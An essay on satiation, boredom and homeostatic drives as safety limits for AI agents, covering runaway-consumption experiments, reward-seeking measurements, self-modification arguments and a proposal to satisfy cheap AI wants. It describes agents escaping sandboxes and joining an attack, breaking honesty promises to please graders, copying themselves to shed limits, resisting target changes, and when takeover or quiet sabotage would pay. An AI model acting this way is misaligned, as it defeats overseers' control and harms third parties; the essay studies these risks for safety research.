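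A half-finished job can also be worse than one the agent never started. For example, an agent might be moving a hospital's patient records to a new computer system. Doctors can work safely with either system, but if the agent leaves when half of each record has been moved, a doctor may find a patient's prescriptions and miss the patient's allergies. The strength of the agent's other needs doesn't reflect this danger, since it depends only on how long the agent has neglected them.

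A designer could therefore let the agent switch only at safe stopping points, such as after it has copied and checked one patient's complete record. People could also use these points to interrupt the agent or shut it down. But some jobs have long stretches without a safe stopping point. A surgical robot that has opened an artery must close it before doing anything else. During such stretches the agent is designed to pursue only one need, so the designer has to rely on some other limit to keep it safe. An agent that can decide which stopping points are safe could also put off switching indefinitely.

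### Two targets, one of them abandoned

Language models have shown the opposite failure, in which an agent serves only one of its needs. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on tasks made up entirely of numbers. At each step the model received the current levels, its latest rewards and the full history of the run, and replied with one or two whole numbers for how much to take. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 100 steps each time.

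| Task | What the model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable stock | Harvest a resource that regrows faster when more of it is left | Claude took too much and GPT took too little |
| One target | Keep a level near its target despite random changes | Both mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Do the same for two independent levels | Both sometimes pushed one level far past its target |
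| Two growing stores | Divide up to 10 units per step between two goods with diminishing returns | Both tended to put everything into one |

The researchers told the models the reward for each objective separately and never combined the rewards, so that a model could see which objective it was neglecting.

In one run of the task with two targets, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for 41 steps. Then it began taking three or four units of the second good at almost every step, whether or not its level was already too high. The amounts it took rose to about ten units before falling again, and the run ended with the good's level 227 units above its target of 100.

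The most extreme run went wrong much sooner. The model started to overconsume the second good at step 8, and by step 30 the level was 301 units too high. From step 31 it took 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and kept raising the amount by five with only brief interruptions. At step 99 it took 325 units. The run ended 10,978 units past the target.

The model gained very little from this. It earned one point for each unit it took, but lost ten points for every unit of distance once a level was more than 10 units from its target. At step 99 it gained 325 points and lost about 110,000. It was still managing the first good, whose level was only 3 units above its target at the end, so it had not become incoherent.

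Runs of the task with two growing stores also became one-sided. Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its ten units fairly evenly, but from step 11 gave them all to the first store. After 100 steps the stores held 1,076 and 154 units. The rewards were logarithmic, so this earned about 254 points, while an even split would have earned about 337. A penalty for imbalance also subtracted 460 points on the last step alone, when the harvest earned less than one.

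Telling the models to balance the two stores helped, but did not always work. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini started with an even split but was putting everything into the second store by step 6.

Failures on the renewable stock were milder. In one run, GPT-4o mini repeatedly cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units, even when the stock was at its maximum of 20. Under the regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 units at every step without reducing the stock.

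In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that models usually did not recover after such a change, although some runs succeeded to the end. They examined individual runs because the failures started at different times and affected different goods, so averages would have hidden the patterns. They did not publish failure rates, so these examples show that runaway behaviour can happen in a very simple task, but not how often.

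### Why the models may have run away

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, but they did not design their experiments to decide between them. One explanation is self-imitation. A language model continues text, and in a long run most of the text in its context is its own earlier answers, so it may start to continue the pattern of those answers instead of responding to the levels. The sequence 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and the cycle of 2, 3 and 4 are both patterns that such a model could easily continue.

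Psychologists have described something similar in people and animals. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* discusses perseveration, the repetition of past responses whether or not they still help, and an opposite tendency to alternate just as inflexibly. This inflexibility differs from the hysteresis that prevents dithering, where an agent stays with one activity only until a rival need is large enough to overcome a margin. In the most extreme run, the model kept taking more even at a deviation of more than 10,000 units.

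The latest revision of *BioBlue* puts this explanation first, but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only when there are several objectives. Runs with one target also fill up with the model's own answers, yet the models handled those runs well. They even took nothing while waiting for a high level to fall, which they often failed to do when there were two levels. Hiding the history and showing the model only the current levels could test the explanation. The tasks are simple enough to solve from those levels alone, so if self-imitation is the cause, the models should do better without the history.

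A second explanation is that the models fall back on maximizing when they become uncertain, because much of their training rewards them for getting more of something. This fits the direction of the worst failures, but it does not explain why a model would maximize one good while carefully regulating the other.

The third concerns how companies combine rewards in training. If they add up scores for different goals with fixed weights, a model could learn a general habit of pursuing one goal at the expense of the others. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training with rewards that have diminishing returns or set points instead. But a simple sum can't fully explain the behavior, because the penalties in these tasks were so large that an agent adding up the points at step 99 of the most extreme run would have immediately stopped taking more. The model must have ignored the penalties or failed to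 connect them to its actions.

The researchers also suggest that long, repetitive tasks gradually push a model's internal activity into an unusual state, somewhat like stress, boredom or fatigue in people. If so, something resembling boredom would be making the model less moderate. The evidence is indirect. The researchers cite experiments in which prompts designed to induce stress changed how well models performed, but such prompts are very different from a hundred dull steps.

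The models may also have been too weak to keep track of two quantities over a long run, even though they understood the tasks well enough to do them for a while. Both are far less capable than the models companies now deploy, so the results are poor evidence about current systems. The task with two targets also has a simple solution, which is to take only what each level lacks. A model that can write and run programs could put this rule into code at the start, which would keep its own habits from interfering.

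### The same goals in small worlds

Pihlakas ran related tests in which agents had to move around a five-by-five grid. He compared random movement, rules written by hand for these worlds, GPT-4o mini and several reinforcement learning methods. The reinforcement learning agents trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. GPT-4o mini had one practice episode and one test episode per task, and was shown no rewards during the test. The table gives average scores in worlds whose layout changed between episodes. For DQN and PPO, it gives the scores of the best of three network designs.

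| World | Random | DQN | PPO | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, the more the better | 0.9 | 19.9 | 9.5 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food with a set point | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.3 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food and drink with set points | −181.8 | −182.1 | −184.5 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Food and drink with set points, plus gold | −177.3 | −174.8 | −182.9 | −169.1 | 16.7 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini were almost perfect at collecting food when more was always better. When the food had a set point, they did no better than an agent that moved at random. The hand-written rules did well in both tasks, so the second task was possible.

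These low scores probably come from agents starving rather than eating without limit. GPT-4o mini's unrounded score was −92.75 with one set point and exactly double that, −185.50, with two. Two versions of another learning method also scored exactly −92.75 in a world with a fixed layout. Agents that never ate would get identical scores, which would be unlikely if they had reached the food at different times. With gold available, GPT-4o mini scored about 16 points more, which is consistent with collecting gold while still neglecting food and drink. Starving is a failure to balance needs, but a different one from the runaway consumption in *BioBlue*.

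The results also don't show that DQN cannot learn moderation, since single DQNs reliably reached a range of set points in experiments by Dulberg and colleagues. Those agents received a reward whenever their drive fell, while Pihlakas's agents received a penalty for as long as a level was out of range. An agent that starts starving gets the same kind of penalty at almost every step and may learn little from it. This fits the earlier finding by Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues that homeostatic agents learn best when they are rewarded for a fall in their drive.

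Pihlakas also saw DQN agents that did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. The average would make such an agent look slightly worse than a perfect one, even though it occasionally abandons a need altogether. Short tests can also miss failures. A tester who had stopped GPT-4o mini after 40 steps in the first of the two runaway runs would have recorded a success.

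## Whether training or self-modification would remove the limit

An agent that passes every test of moderation can still lose that trait later. Developers often keep training a model after testing it, and a capable agent may be able to edit its own code or write a successor's. Critics doubt that satiation, habituation or boredom would survive either process, because an agent usually achieves more of a goal without them.

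### Explore first, repeat afterwards

In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky separates the emotion of boredom from its function. Boredom evolved because it made people explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake. An agent that wanted only the benefits of exploring would do most of its exploring early and then stop.

Imagine a bird that will live for 1,000 days among a great many bushes. Each bush yields the same number of berries every day, anywhere from 0 to 10 with equal probability, and the bird has to spend a day at a bush to learn its yield. If it tries n bushes and then stays at the best one, it can expect to gather

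5n + (1,000 − n) × 10n/(n + 1)

berries. The first term is the harvest while exploring, and 10n/(n + 1) is the average yield of the best of n bushes. The total is highest when the bird tries 44 bushes and spends the other 956 days at one of them. A bird with 100 days should try 13 bushes, and one with 10,000 days about 140, so the share of its life that it spends exploring falls from 13% to 1.4%. If the bird with 1,000 days got bored and went on trying a new bush every tenth day, it would gather about 4% less.

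In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe. It would then turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat it until the end of time.

One reply is that these examples assume a world the agent can finish exploring. While most options are untested, avoiding the ones it has already tried is an efficient way to search, and it looks like boredom from outside. If the bushes changed every season, the bird would have to keep sampling all its life. The simulations by Dubey and colleagues fit this reply, because habituation helped their agents mainly when the food moved.

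Yudkowsky's efficient agent would also keep exploring as long as exploring helped it achieve its goals, so the disagreement is largely about how soon the useful discoveries run out. This matters less for safety than it seems to, because exploring for this reason doesn't limit how much an agent tries to get. A bird that leaves a bush because better ones may exist is still trying to gather as many berries as it can.

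Even a designer who finds boredom useful might phase it out. A built-in push towards novelty helps a young agent, which knows little about when exploring is worthwhile. An older agent can estimate this case by case, using what decision theorists call the value of information. Suppose that by spending a day at an untried bush, the bird loses 4 berries on average but improves its later harvest by an average of 0.05 berries a day. With 900 days left, the trial adds about 45 berries to later harvests. With ten days left, it adds less than half a berry, which doesn't make up for the 4 lost. A fixed boredom drive would push equally hard in both cases, so a designer who cared only about results would let it fade as the agent learned to make the calculation, as engineers already do with novelty bonuses.

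Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that starts with a drive like curiosity might itself replace that drive. They allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies as ends in themselves, as people did. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, they answer more briefly that an AI making titanium cubes isn't giving a wrong answer to the question of how to have fun, because nothing in its motivation refers to fun.

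Human boredom also has exceptions that a designer would have to reproduce. Yudkowsky points out that people don't tire of breathing, or of changing their beliefs when the evidence changes, although both are highly repetitive. An agent that could get bored with checking its instructions would be worse than one that never got bored. The definition of novelty also matters. Yudkowsky notes that slightly changing the pixel colours doesn't make a video game level new to a person, but might make it new to an agent that judges sameness differently.

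### Which traits training spreads

Training can stop a drive from fading even if nobody intends it to. An agent trying to fix a fault in a program might have a 3% chance of success at each step. It would succeed 46% of the time if it lost interest after 20 steps, and 95% of the time if it carried on for 100. A reward of one point per finished task therefore favours persistence.

A penalty for each step makes an agent give up after trying for a while only if the penalty grows. If it is 0.001 points for the first step, 0.002 for the second and so on, the best policy is to stop after about 30 steps. With a fixed penalty, the agent has no reason to stop later if it was right to start, because the chance of success is the same at every step. Another step is always worth taking if the fixed penalty is below 0.03 points, and even the first isn't worth taking if it is higher.

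Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such effects with an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can score from the model's answers alone, it reduces to

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when they tend to rise together. Suppose one in five of an agent's attempts show a fading drive, and an update multiplies the probability of those attempts by 0.9. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.02, so the share falls from 20% to 18%. If every later update reduced the odds by the same proportion, about 6% of attempts would still show the fading drive after ten updates.

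Training can change how common a trait is even when the reward does not depend on it. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only the quality of the answers. An unrewarded trait became more common when it tended to accompany good answers and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. Similar support came from a small language model trained on arithmetic questions that included another person's suggested answer. The model was rewarded only for being correct, and the equation closely tracked how its tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed.

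The equation is better at explaining a change than at forecasting one, because ω depends on the model's probabilities after the update. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to make the forecast in advance. At each batch of training, a behaviour's weight in the model, on a logarithmic scale, changes by

κη × π × Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and Ā is their average advantage, meaning how far their reward lies above that of other attempts at the same task. The constant κη depends on the training recipe, and the developers fitted it to one run and reused it for others. With the same disadvantage, a behaviour in half of all attempts loses weight ten times as fast as one in a twentieth of them. A designer could use this to check whether training is about to erode a fading drive: measure how often the drive makes the agent stop, and how much reward it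 loses by stopping.

Training might instead spread a concern with reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the process that scores its answers, rewards. A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically when the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created a conflict between what users want and what the grader rewards.

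Researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the copies write code in different styles, the difference shows whose wishes the model follows. The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority, and on short programming tasks it identified the right authority each time.

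They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to grow during training, though the trend varied between tests. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to break a promise of honesty to a supervisor to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

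| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap is more informative than the separate percentages. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot break far fewer promises than before, probably because they made honesty more salient. The researchers also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Training it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

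Reward-seeking does not grow in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

The variety of the training may matter. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety makes it dominate even if it starts out very rare. If a developer spreads 10,000 updates over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gains from about 100 updates, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can gain from all 10,000. Testing such arguments on real models requires measuring the pressures involved. Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for this in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

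None of this work measured whether a drive fades, so it is only indirect evidence about satiation. It does suggest how training could produce a model that merely appears satiated. A reward-seeking model trained on a homeostatic reward might stop at 20 berries because it believed the grader wanted 20. It would pass the same tests as a satiated agent, but might keep gathering when it saw no grader or thought the grader wanted more. Further training would not necessarily correct this behaviour, because a model that guesses the grader's wishes well gets as much reward as one that does what its developers intend.

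Developers can also select for the traits they want. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded truthfulness, willingness to accept correction and similar traits in realistic scenarios. A 20-billion-parameter model improved in areas outside its training and on separate alignment tests, and it resisted prompts that tried to give it a harmful persona. Two other models improved much less. The researchers attribute this mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having little room to improve.

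Training could reward moderation, which by Price's equation would spread if the agents that stopped in time received more reward than those that carried on. The reward would have to favour stopping across most of the training, because thousands of tasks that reward only completion could easily outweigh a few that teach moderation. Later training for some other purpose could also make a drive harder to satisfy.

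### When an agent would keep its own satiety

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2011 that an easy way for a satisficer that can rewrite itself to reach its threshold is to become a maximizer. A maximizer with the same utility function expects to do at least as well, because it never passes up a better option. Deleting the code that makes the satisficer stop at the threshold may also be much simpler than working out a plan.

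This makes the change acceptable to a satisficer, but not preferable. A satisficer that wants at least ten berries would be equally satisfied with picking ten by hand or turning itself into a machine that picks every berry in the county. Its choice depends on which acceptable option it considers first, which is a poor safeguard. An agent of the kind Dima and colleagues describe, which aims for exactly ten berries, would reject the machine.

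A penalty for effort gives an agent a positive reason to escape the limit. The earlier agent that wants ten paperclips loses 0.001 of its utility for each hour of work. It is 99.9% sure of success, so it can gain at most another 0.001, and building a fortress would take far too long to be worthwhile. But if it needs only half an hour to copy its own program without the penalty and start the copy on a rented computer, it loses 0.0005. The copy has no reason to limit its work, so it builds the fortress, which might bring the chance of failure close to zero. The agent would then gain nearly 0.001, more than it lost by making the copy.

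Having several needs doesn't by itself prevent this. The agent can attend to its other needs while the copy works on the paperclips.

Pihlakas replies that building such a helper would carry a significant penalty if the agent is held responsible for everything the helper does. A well-designed agent would count the helper's side effects against its own needs, and would build only helpers that respect those needs and apply diminishing returns to tasks such as fortifying walls. If the agent needs to leave other people's land undisturbed, and the penalty is the square of the area taken, a fortress that takes up ten units of that land incurs a penalty of 100, compared with a possible gain of 0.001. He describes homeostasis as one of several properties a safe agent needs, and does not claim that it is enough.

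His reply works for harms that the agent foresees and has a need to avoid. It offers little protection against harms the designer left out, and a penalty on effort has the same weakness.

An agent's willingness to remove its own limit depends on whether the limit is part of what it values. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that maximizes titanium cubes and considers changing itself to seek happiness. Its later self would be glad of the change, but the AI judges by its present goal, expects fewer cubes, and declines. They use this example to argue that an AI will not adopt human drives it lacks. By the same reasoning, an agent that already values having enough, or values variety for its own sake, should decline to give that up.

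The table applies this test to agents that now gather 20 berries and could turn themselves into agents that gather 1,000.

| What the agent values | The change, by its present standard | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Having 20 berries, with utility −(x − 20)² | Utility falls from 0 to −960,400 | Keep the limit |
| As many berries as possible, with a separate rule to stop at 20 | 980 more berries | Remove the rule |
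| Berries, with the bounded utility 1 − e^(−x) | Utility rises by about two billionths | Keep the limit unless the change is almost free |
| Berries, according to how hungry it is now | A large gain when hungry, none when full | Remove the limit when hungry |

An agent in the first row protects its satiety from everyone, including its owner. If the owner later wants 30 berries a day, the agent expects a loss of 100 by its present standard and has some reason to resist. A designer who wants the owner to be able to change the target has to make the agent value that ability too.

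The last row concerns short-sighted agents, which value future berries by their present hunger. When the need is 0.8, the first portion is worth 0.28, so such an agent would expect 1,000 portions to be worth 280. It would make itself insatiable when hungry but see no point in doing so when full. Testers who examined it only when it was full would miss this, as with the rats and the salt lever.

An agent may also value what a drive protects while disliking the drive itself. People with debts sometimes take stimulants to concentrate on a dull job, and others take weight-loss drugs to feel full sooner. Both groups alter a signal to serve something they care about more. This can weaken a limit, as with boredom, or strengthen one, as with fullness. An artificial agent with an urgent need could likewise suppress its boredom, even if it valued variety in general.

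An agent that wants to keep a limit might still lose it. If each rewrite of the agent's code carried a 1% risk of damaging the limit unnoticed, the limit would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites.

All of this assumes that an advanced agent judges every change by a fixed goal, and it isn't obvious why it should. People are the most familiar example of capable general agents, and their goals change over a lifetime, often with their approval. Some give up meat because they have come to care about animals. Others lose a religious faith that had organized their lives, or have children partly because they expect parenthood to change what they value. An agent whose goals change in this way might neither defend its satiety nor set out to remove it. The limit could instead drift, which would make it hard to predict from the agent's present values.

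Bodily needs are much steadier than most human values. It is easier to talk people out of a political opinion than out of eating, although hunger strikers show that a learned conviction can override even hunger. But steady needs do not keep people's behaviour modest. People foresee that they will be hungry and cold again, so they clear forests for farmland and build power stations.

### A few wants in control of a large system

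Zador bases his case for copying the brain on this steadiness. His essay for The Transmitter opens with an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in supposedly sealed environments. They broke out and began communicating, and about 700 joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should do no unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, but another urged it to continue, and the first agent gave in. Some agents left the attack, but hardly any tried to warn a person.

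In Zador's usage, a system knows about a harm if it holds that information somewhere, and cares only if the information affects its behaviour. By this definition, the agents knew but did not care. He argues that in brains, a few wants keep their influence on behaviour.

The AgRP neurons show part of what such an arrangement involves. The rest of the brain can learn many skills for obtaining food without changing the need that these few cells respond to. Learning also widens the range of cues that affect the cells, as when a mouse links a new food to its calories. Most language models have no comparable division. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, then reward helpful and harmless behaviour by adjusting the same network that holds their knowledge.

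To copy the brain's arrangement, an engineer would therefore need a part of the system that measures needs and that later training cannot alter. This is feasible. In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained only the later layers of a network, so that a trait they were measuring in an earlier layer kept the same meaning throughout. But the later layers can learn to ignore a signal from a frozen part, in which case the agent would still know about its need, in Zador's sense, but would not care about it.

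So the connection from the need to the action would also need protection, and it would have to work for foods, tools and situations that did not exist when the engineer designed it. Brains do this imperfectly. Yudkowsky notes that people who use contraception still enjoy sex, so a want can keep driving behavior when it no longer serves the purpose it evolved for. A want that engineers installed for safety could likewise keep driving behavior without serving that purpose.

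### Boredom learned from human text

Language models might already have something like boredom, because they learn from text by people who get bored. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a chance to show it by connecting the model to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen copies each spent 30 hours there without a task. Every hour, the island returned to its starting state and the agent lost its working memory, keeping only the files it had written.

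None of the agents settled on one goal and pursued it to the end. They built towers, climbed hills, bowled the rock at cubes and ran experiments on the island's physics. One drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking a list of its earlier figures and choosing one that wasn't on it. Sometimes an agent rested, answering each automatic request to continue with a single full stop.

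Some of this variety is slight by Yudkowsky's standard. The agent whose run the paper follows most closely spent the last 15 hours arranging the same cubes into a different pattern each hour, first shapes such as a star and an octagon, then constellations. Whether each pattern counts as a new activity depends on how finely one distinguishes activities.

The prompt also makes the behaviour hard to interpret. A file in each agent's workspace described it as curious and included the line "You get bored easily." Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without this file and with a shorter prompt. This is a fairer test of what the model does unprompted, but an agent that plays without being told to may still be imitating people. In Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026), the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu raises both the prompt and imitation as possible explanations.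 Phillip Isola, one of the MIT researchers, says in the same article that the system learned from human culture and did not magically decide to play.

For safety, it may not matter whether the boredom is genuine, as long as it is reliable. *BioBlue* suggests that it is unreliable, since the runaway models repeated or steadily increased their harvests through a hundred dull steps. Those models were older and weaker and had a definite task, so the comparison is loose. In the MIT study, more capable models played more. An AI judge gave the Opus agents about five times the play score of agents running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This is some evidence against the idea that play disappears as models improve.

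The play was useful, which supports the view that boredom helps an agent achieve its goals. Cloos and colleagues later gave the agents an hour to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point. Those that had spent 30 hours on the island placed 10.3 objects there on average, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. Six of the agents had discovered that a cube flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump, which the designers did not know their simulator allowed. Experience did not always help, because some agents had written down false beliefs and kept acting on them.

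An unexpected technique is harmless on an island in a sealed simulation, but the researchers warn that agents should not improvise on a road or in a factory, and that self-directed play can conflict with following instructions. Boredom, if that is what it was, kept these agents from fixating on one activity, but it also led them to learn behaviors that nobody had planned for.

A disposition that comes from a prompt is also easy to lose. The MIT agents could rewrite most of the files in their workspace, including their memories. The file that described them as easily bored ended with a request not to modify it.

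## Satisfying the cheap wants of a trained model

A developer who doubts that a built-in limit would survive training could instead start with the wants that training has already produced. These can include wants that nobody intended, such as a wish for high scores. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in March 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that works on ways to use AI systems whose goals may be wrong, Alex Mallen proposes that developers find out which of these unintended wants take little to satisfy. Developers would then satisfy them for as long as they don't catch the model undermining their control.

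Under this plan, developers give the model what it wants without changing its wants, so the plan works only if they can fully satisfy those wants.

### Cheap wants and ambitious ones

A want is cheap if developers can satisfy it at little expense and without giving up control. Mallen's main candidate is reward-seeking, the trait that Højmark and colleagues measured in snapshots of o3. If a model wants a high score from a grader, developers can give it one. If it wants a training update based on a high reward, they can compute the update and throw it away, provided the model doesn't care whether the update reaches the version that people use. Computing an update for every answer would add about 70% to the cost of running the model.

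Some ambitious wants sound much like cheap ones. A model might want high scores because they will bring it power later, or want its updates to shape whichever model does the company's most important work. Granting either would be expensive or dangerous.

Developers can't yet tell these cases apart reliably. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that a model may value a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A guaranteed high score would satisfy only the first kind of model. *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking* (2026), by researchers who worked on the o3 experiment, says the results fit both explanations, although the researchers think current models mostly want approval for its own sake. They suggest testing this by changing what a model believes about its graders' power over its long-term goals. If its behaviour changes,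 it probably wants approval as a means.

### The hungry dog

Mallen compares cheap wants to hunger. Hunger did not evolve to make people good, but a well-fed person can easily be good. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so most stable societies try to make sure people can feed themselves honestly.

Hunger can also make an animal obedient. A hungry dog works harder for treats, but only while obeying the trainer is the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or someone has spilled a bag of food nearby, a hungry dog is less helpful than a full one.

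When a model fixes a fault that an automatic test can detect, its developers control the score it receives. They have much less control when it assesses whether the next model is safe, because people struggle to check such work and the model may earn a high score by making it look thorough. Mallen thinks satiation is most promising for a model that largely wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but whose desire for high scores makes its safety research sloppy.

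He also applies the idea to a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an AI called Alex sometimes hides flaws in its work to get more reward. The developers punish whatever they catch, which favours versions of Alex that are harder to catch, and eventually Alex seizes control of its reward. If the developers had given Alex nearly full reward for every task on which they didn't catch it subverting them, it would have had little to gain by hiding flaws or taking over.

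### Finding the right payment

To learn how much a model needs, developers offer it choices and honestly carry out whatever it chooses:

1. They take a task of the kind the model will do in deployment.
2. They fix a neutral outcome for a model that they catch, such as no payment or the average reward from recent training. A harsh penalty would work as a threat, which Mallen wants to avoid.
3. They choose a satiation level, such as 0.99.
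4. They offer the model either a guaranteed payment or a lottery. The lottery gives a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing the model wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome. They adjust the payment until the model is indifferent between the two.
5. They repeat this with other tasks until they can predict the right payment, then pay it throughout deployment while the model appears to cooperate. They may add a small bonus for good work.

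A lottery can measure how quickly a want is satisfied. Suppose two models want their developers to give money to charity, and the most the developers will give is $100. Each model is offered a lottery with a 99% chance of a $100 donation and a 1% chance of nothing, or a smaller donation that is certain. For the first model, a donation of x dollars has a value of 1 − e^(−x/10), so $46 is worth about 99% as much as $100, and the model accepts $46 in place of the lottery. The second model values every dollar equally and accepts no less than $99. If the top donation were $1 million, the first model would still accept $46, while the second would require $990,000.

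Some models might prefer the lottery however large the payment. Developers could then pay them in lottery tickets, with a chance of winning equal to

0.99 + 0.01 × score on the task

where the score lies between 0 and 1. A model with half marks would have a 99.5% chance of the prize, and one that the developers caught would have none.

The procedure assumes that the model wants something the company can give it separately for each task. A model might instead want the company to store its weights, the numbers it learned in training, permanently. Storing them is a single decision, so the company can't honestly offer it as a reward in one experiment after another. It would have to ask the model how much it cares about storage, or pose hypothetical choices.

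### When subversion does not pay

Suppose the model values the cheap thing it wants most at 1 and the neutral outcome at 0. A lottery with a 99% chance of the first and a 1% chance of the second is then worth 0.99 to the model, and so is the payment it would accept instead. A model that cooperates receives this payment only if the developers keep their word, so cooperation is worth 0.99 times its confidence that they will.

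If the model tries to overpower the developers, it gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The attempt is therefore worth exactly its chance of success, and subversion does not pay as long as

chance of success < satiation level × confidence of being paid

| Satiation level | Confidence of being paid | Subversion pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 79% |
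| 0.99 | 30% | 30% |

A generous developer whom the model distrusts gets no more protection than a stingy one whom it trusts completely.

The condition assumes that every unintended want is cheap to satisfy. If taking control would also bring the model something it values ten times as much as the best cheap prize, an 8% chance of success would be enough to justify the attempt, even if the model were 80% confident of getting the cheap prize otherwise.

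It also assumes that the model always loses its payment when an attempt fails. If half of all failures went unnoticed, the threshold of 79% would drop to about 66%, and if nine in ten did, it would drop to about 28%. Satiation therefore deters open rebellion much better than it deters quiet sabotage, whose failures are more likely to go unnoticed.

Both probabilities are the model's own estimates, so a model with a poor chance of winning may think it has a good one. Mallen observes that today's models often attempt problems too large for them to finish reliably. The experiments might not reveal this overconfidence because they use lotteries with stated odds, whereas a model planning a takeover has to judge its own abilities.

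### Two conversations with Claude

Mallen tried a small version of the experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He pasted a draft of the proposal into the chat and asked how the Stamp Act mattered to the American Revolution. He offered Claude either $50 to a charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most.

In one conversation Claude chose the donation but doubted that it had stable preferences. In the other, it declined to choose and said that picking a charity would only imitate what a helpful AI would say. It answered the history question both times.

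Claude may lack such wants. But a summary of its reasoning in the second conversation includes the line "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". Mallen takes this as a sign that Claude regarded such wants as unwelcome, which would give it a reason to deny them. Claude had also just read a document explaining what the experimenter hoped to find.

The choices themselves could reveal little. In the first conversation, Mallen had mistakenly made the donation at least as good as the lottery. In the second, the lottery prize was worth up to $60, or $54 on average, while a good answer would have earned a certain $55. Even a model that wanted only the largest donation should therefore have declined the lottery. The full procedure would rely on many choices in real tasks and much less on what a model says about itself. Mallen thinks the biggest obstacle to the plan at present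 is finding out what a model wants.

### What remains once the cheap wants are met

A reader of the proposal objected that good treatment by overseers has historically not ended well. Mallen concedes a related point, that people who oppose a government have more time to organise a rebellion when they don't have to struggle for food.

His example is a model whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once developers satisfy the easy ones, the ambitious ones drive nearly everything else the model does. Mallen replies that the easy motives still matter, because the model would lose what satisfies them if developers caught it misbehaving. He adds that attempts to gain power look more suspicious than honest help, so this risk restrains the worst motives most.

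Satisfying a model's easily satisfied wants can deter a takeover attempt even if the model also has some ambitious wants. Suppose the easily satisfied wants contribute 0.9 to the value of a complete success and the ambitious ones contribute 0.1. With a satiation level of 0.99 and 80% confidence, cooperation is worth 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.71, so the model would need a 71% chance of success to attempt a takeover, only a little below the 79% for a model with no ambitions. But if it could spoil a piece of safety research with no risk of discovery, its easily satisfied wants would be met either way, and its ambitious wants would determine what it did. Before satiation, the wish for a high score might at least have led the model to do work that looked good to a reviewer.

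Developers would therefore need evidence that almost all of a model's unintended wants are cheap, which is much harder to get than evidence that some are. Mallen accepts that satiation would sometimes do more harm than good, and that developers should leave the cheap wants unmet in those cases.

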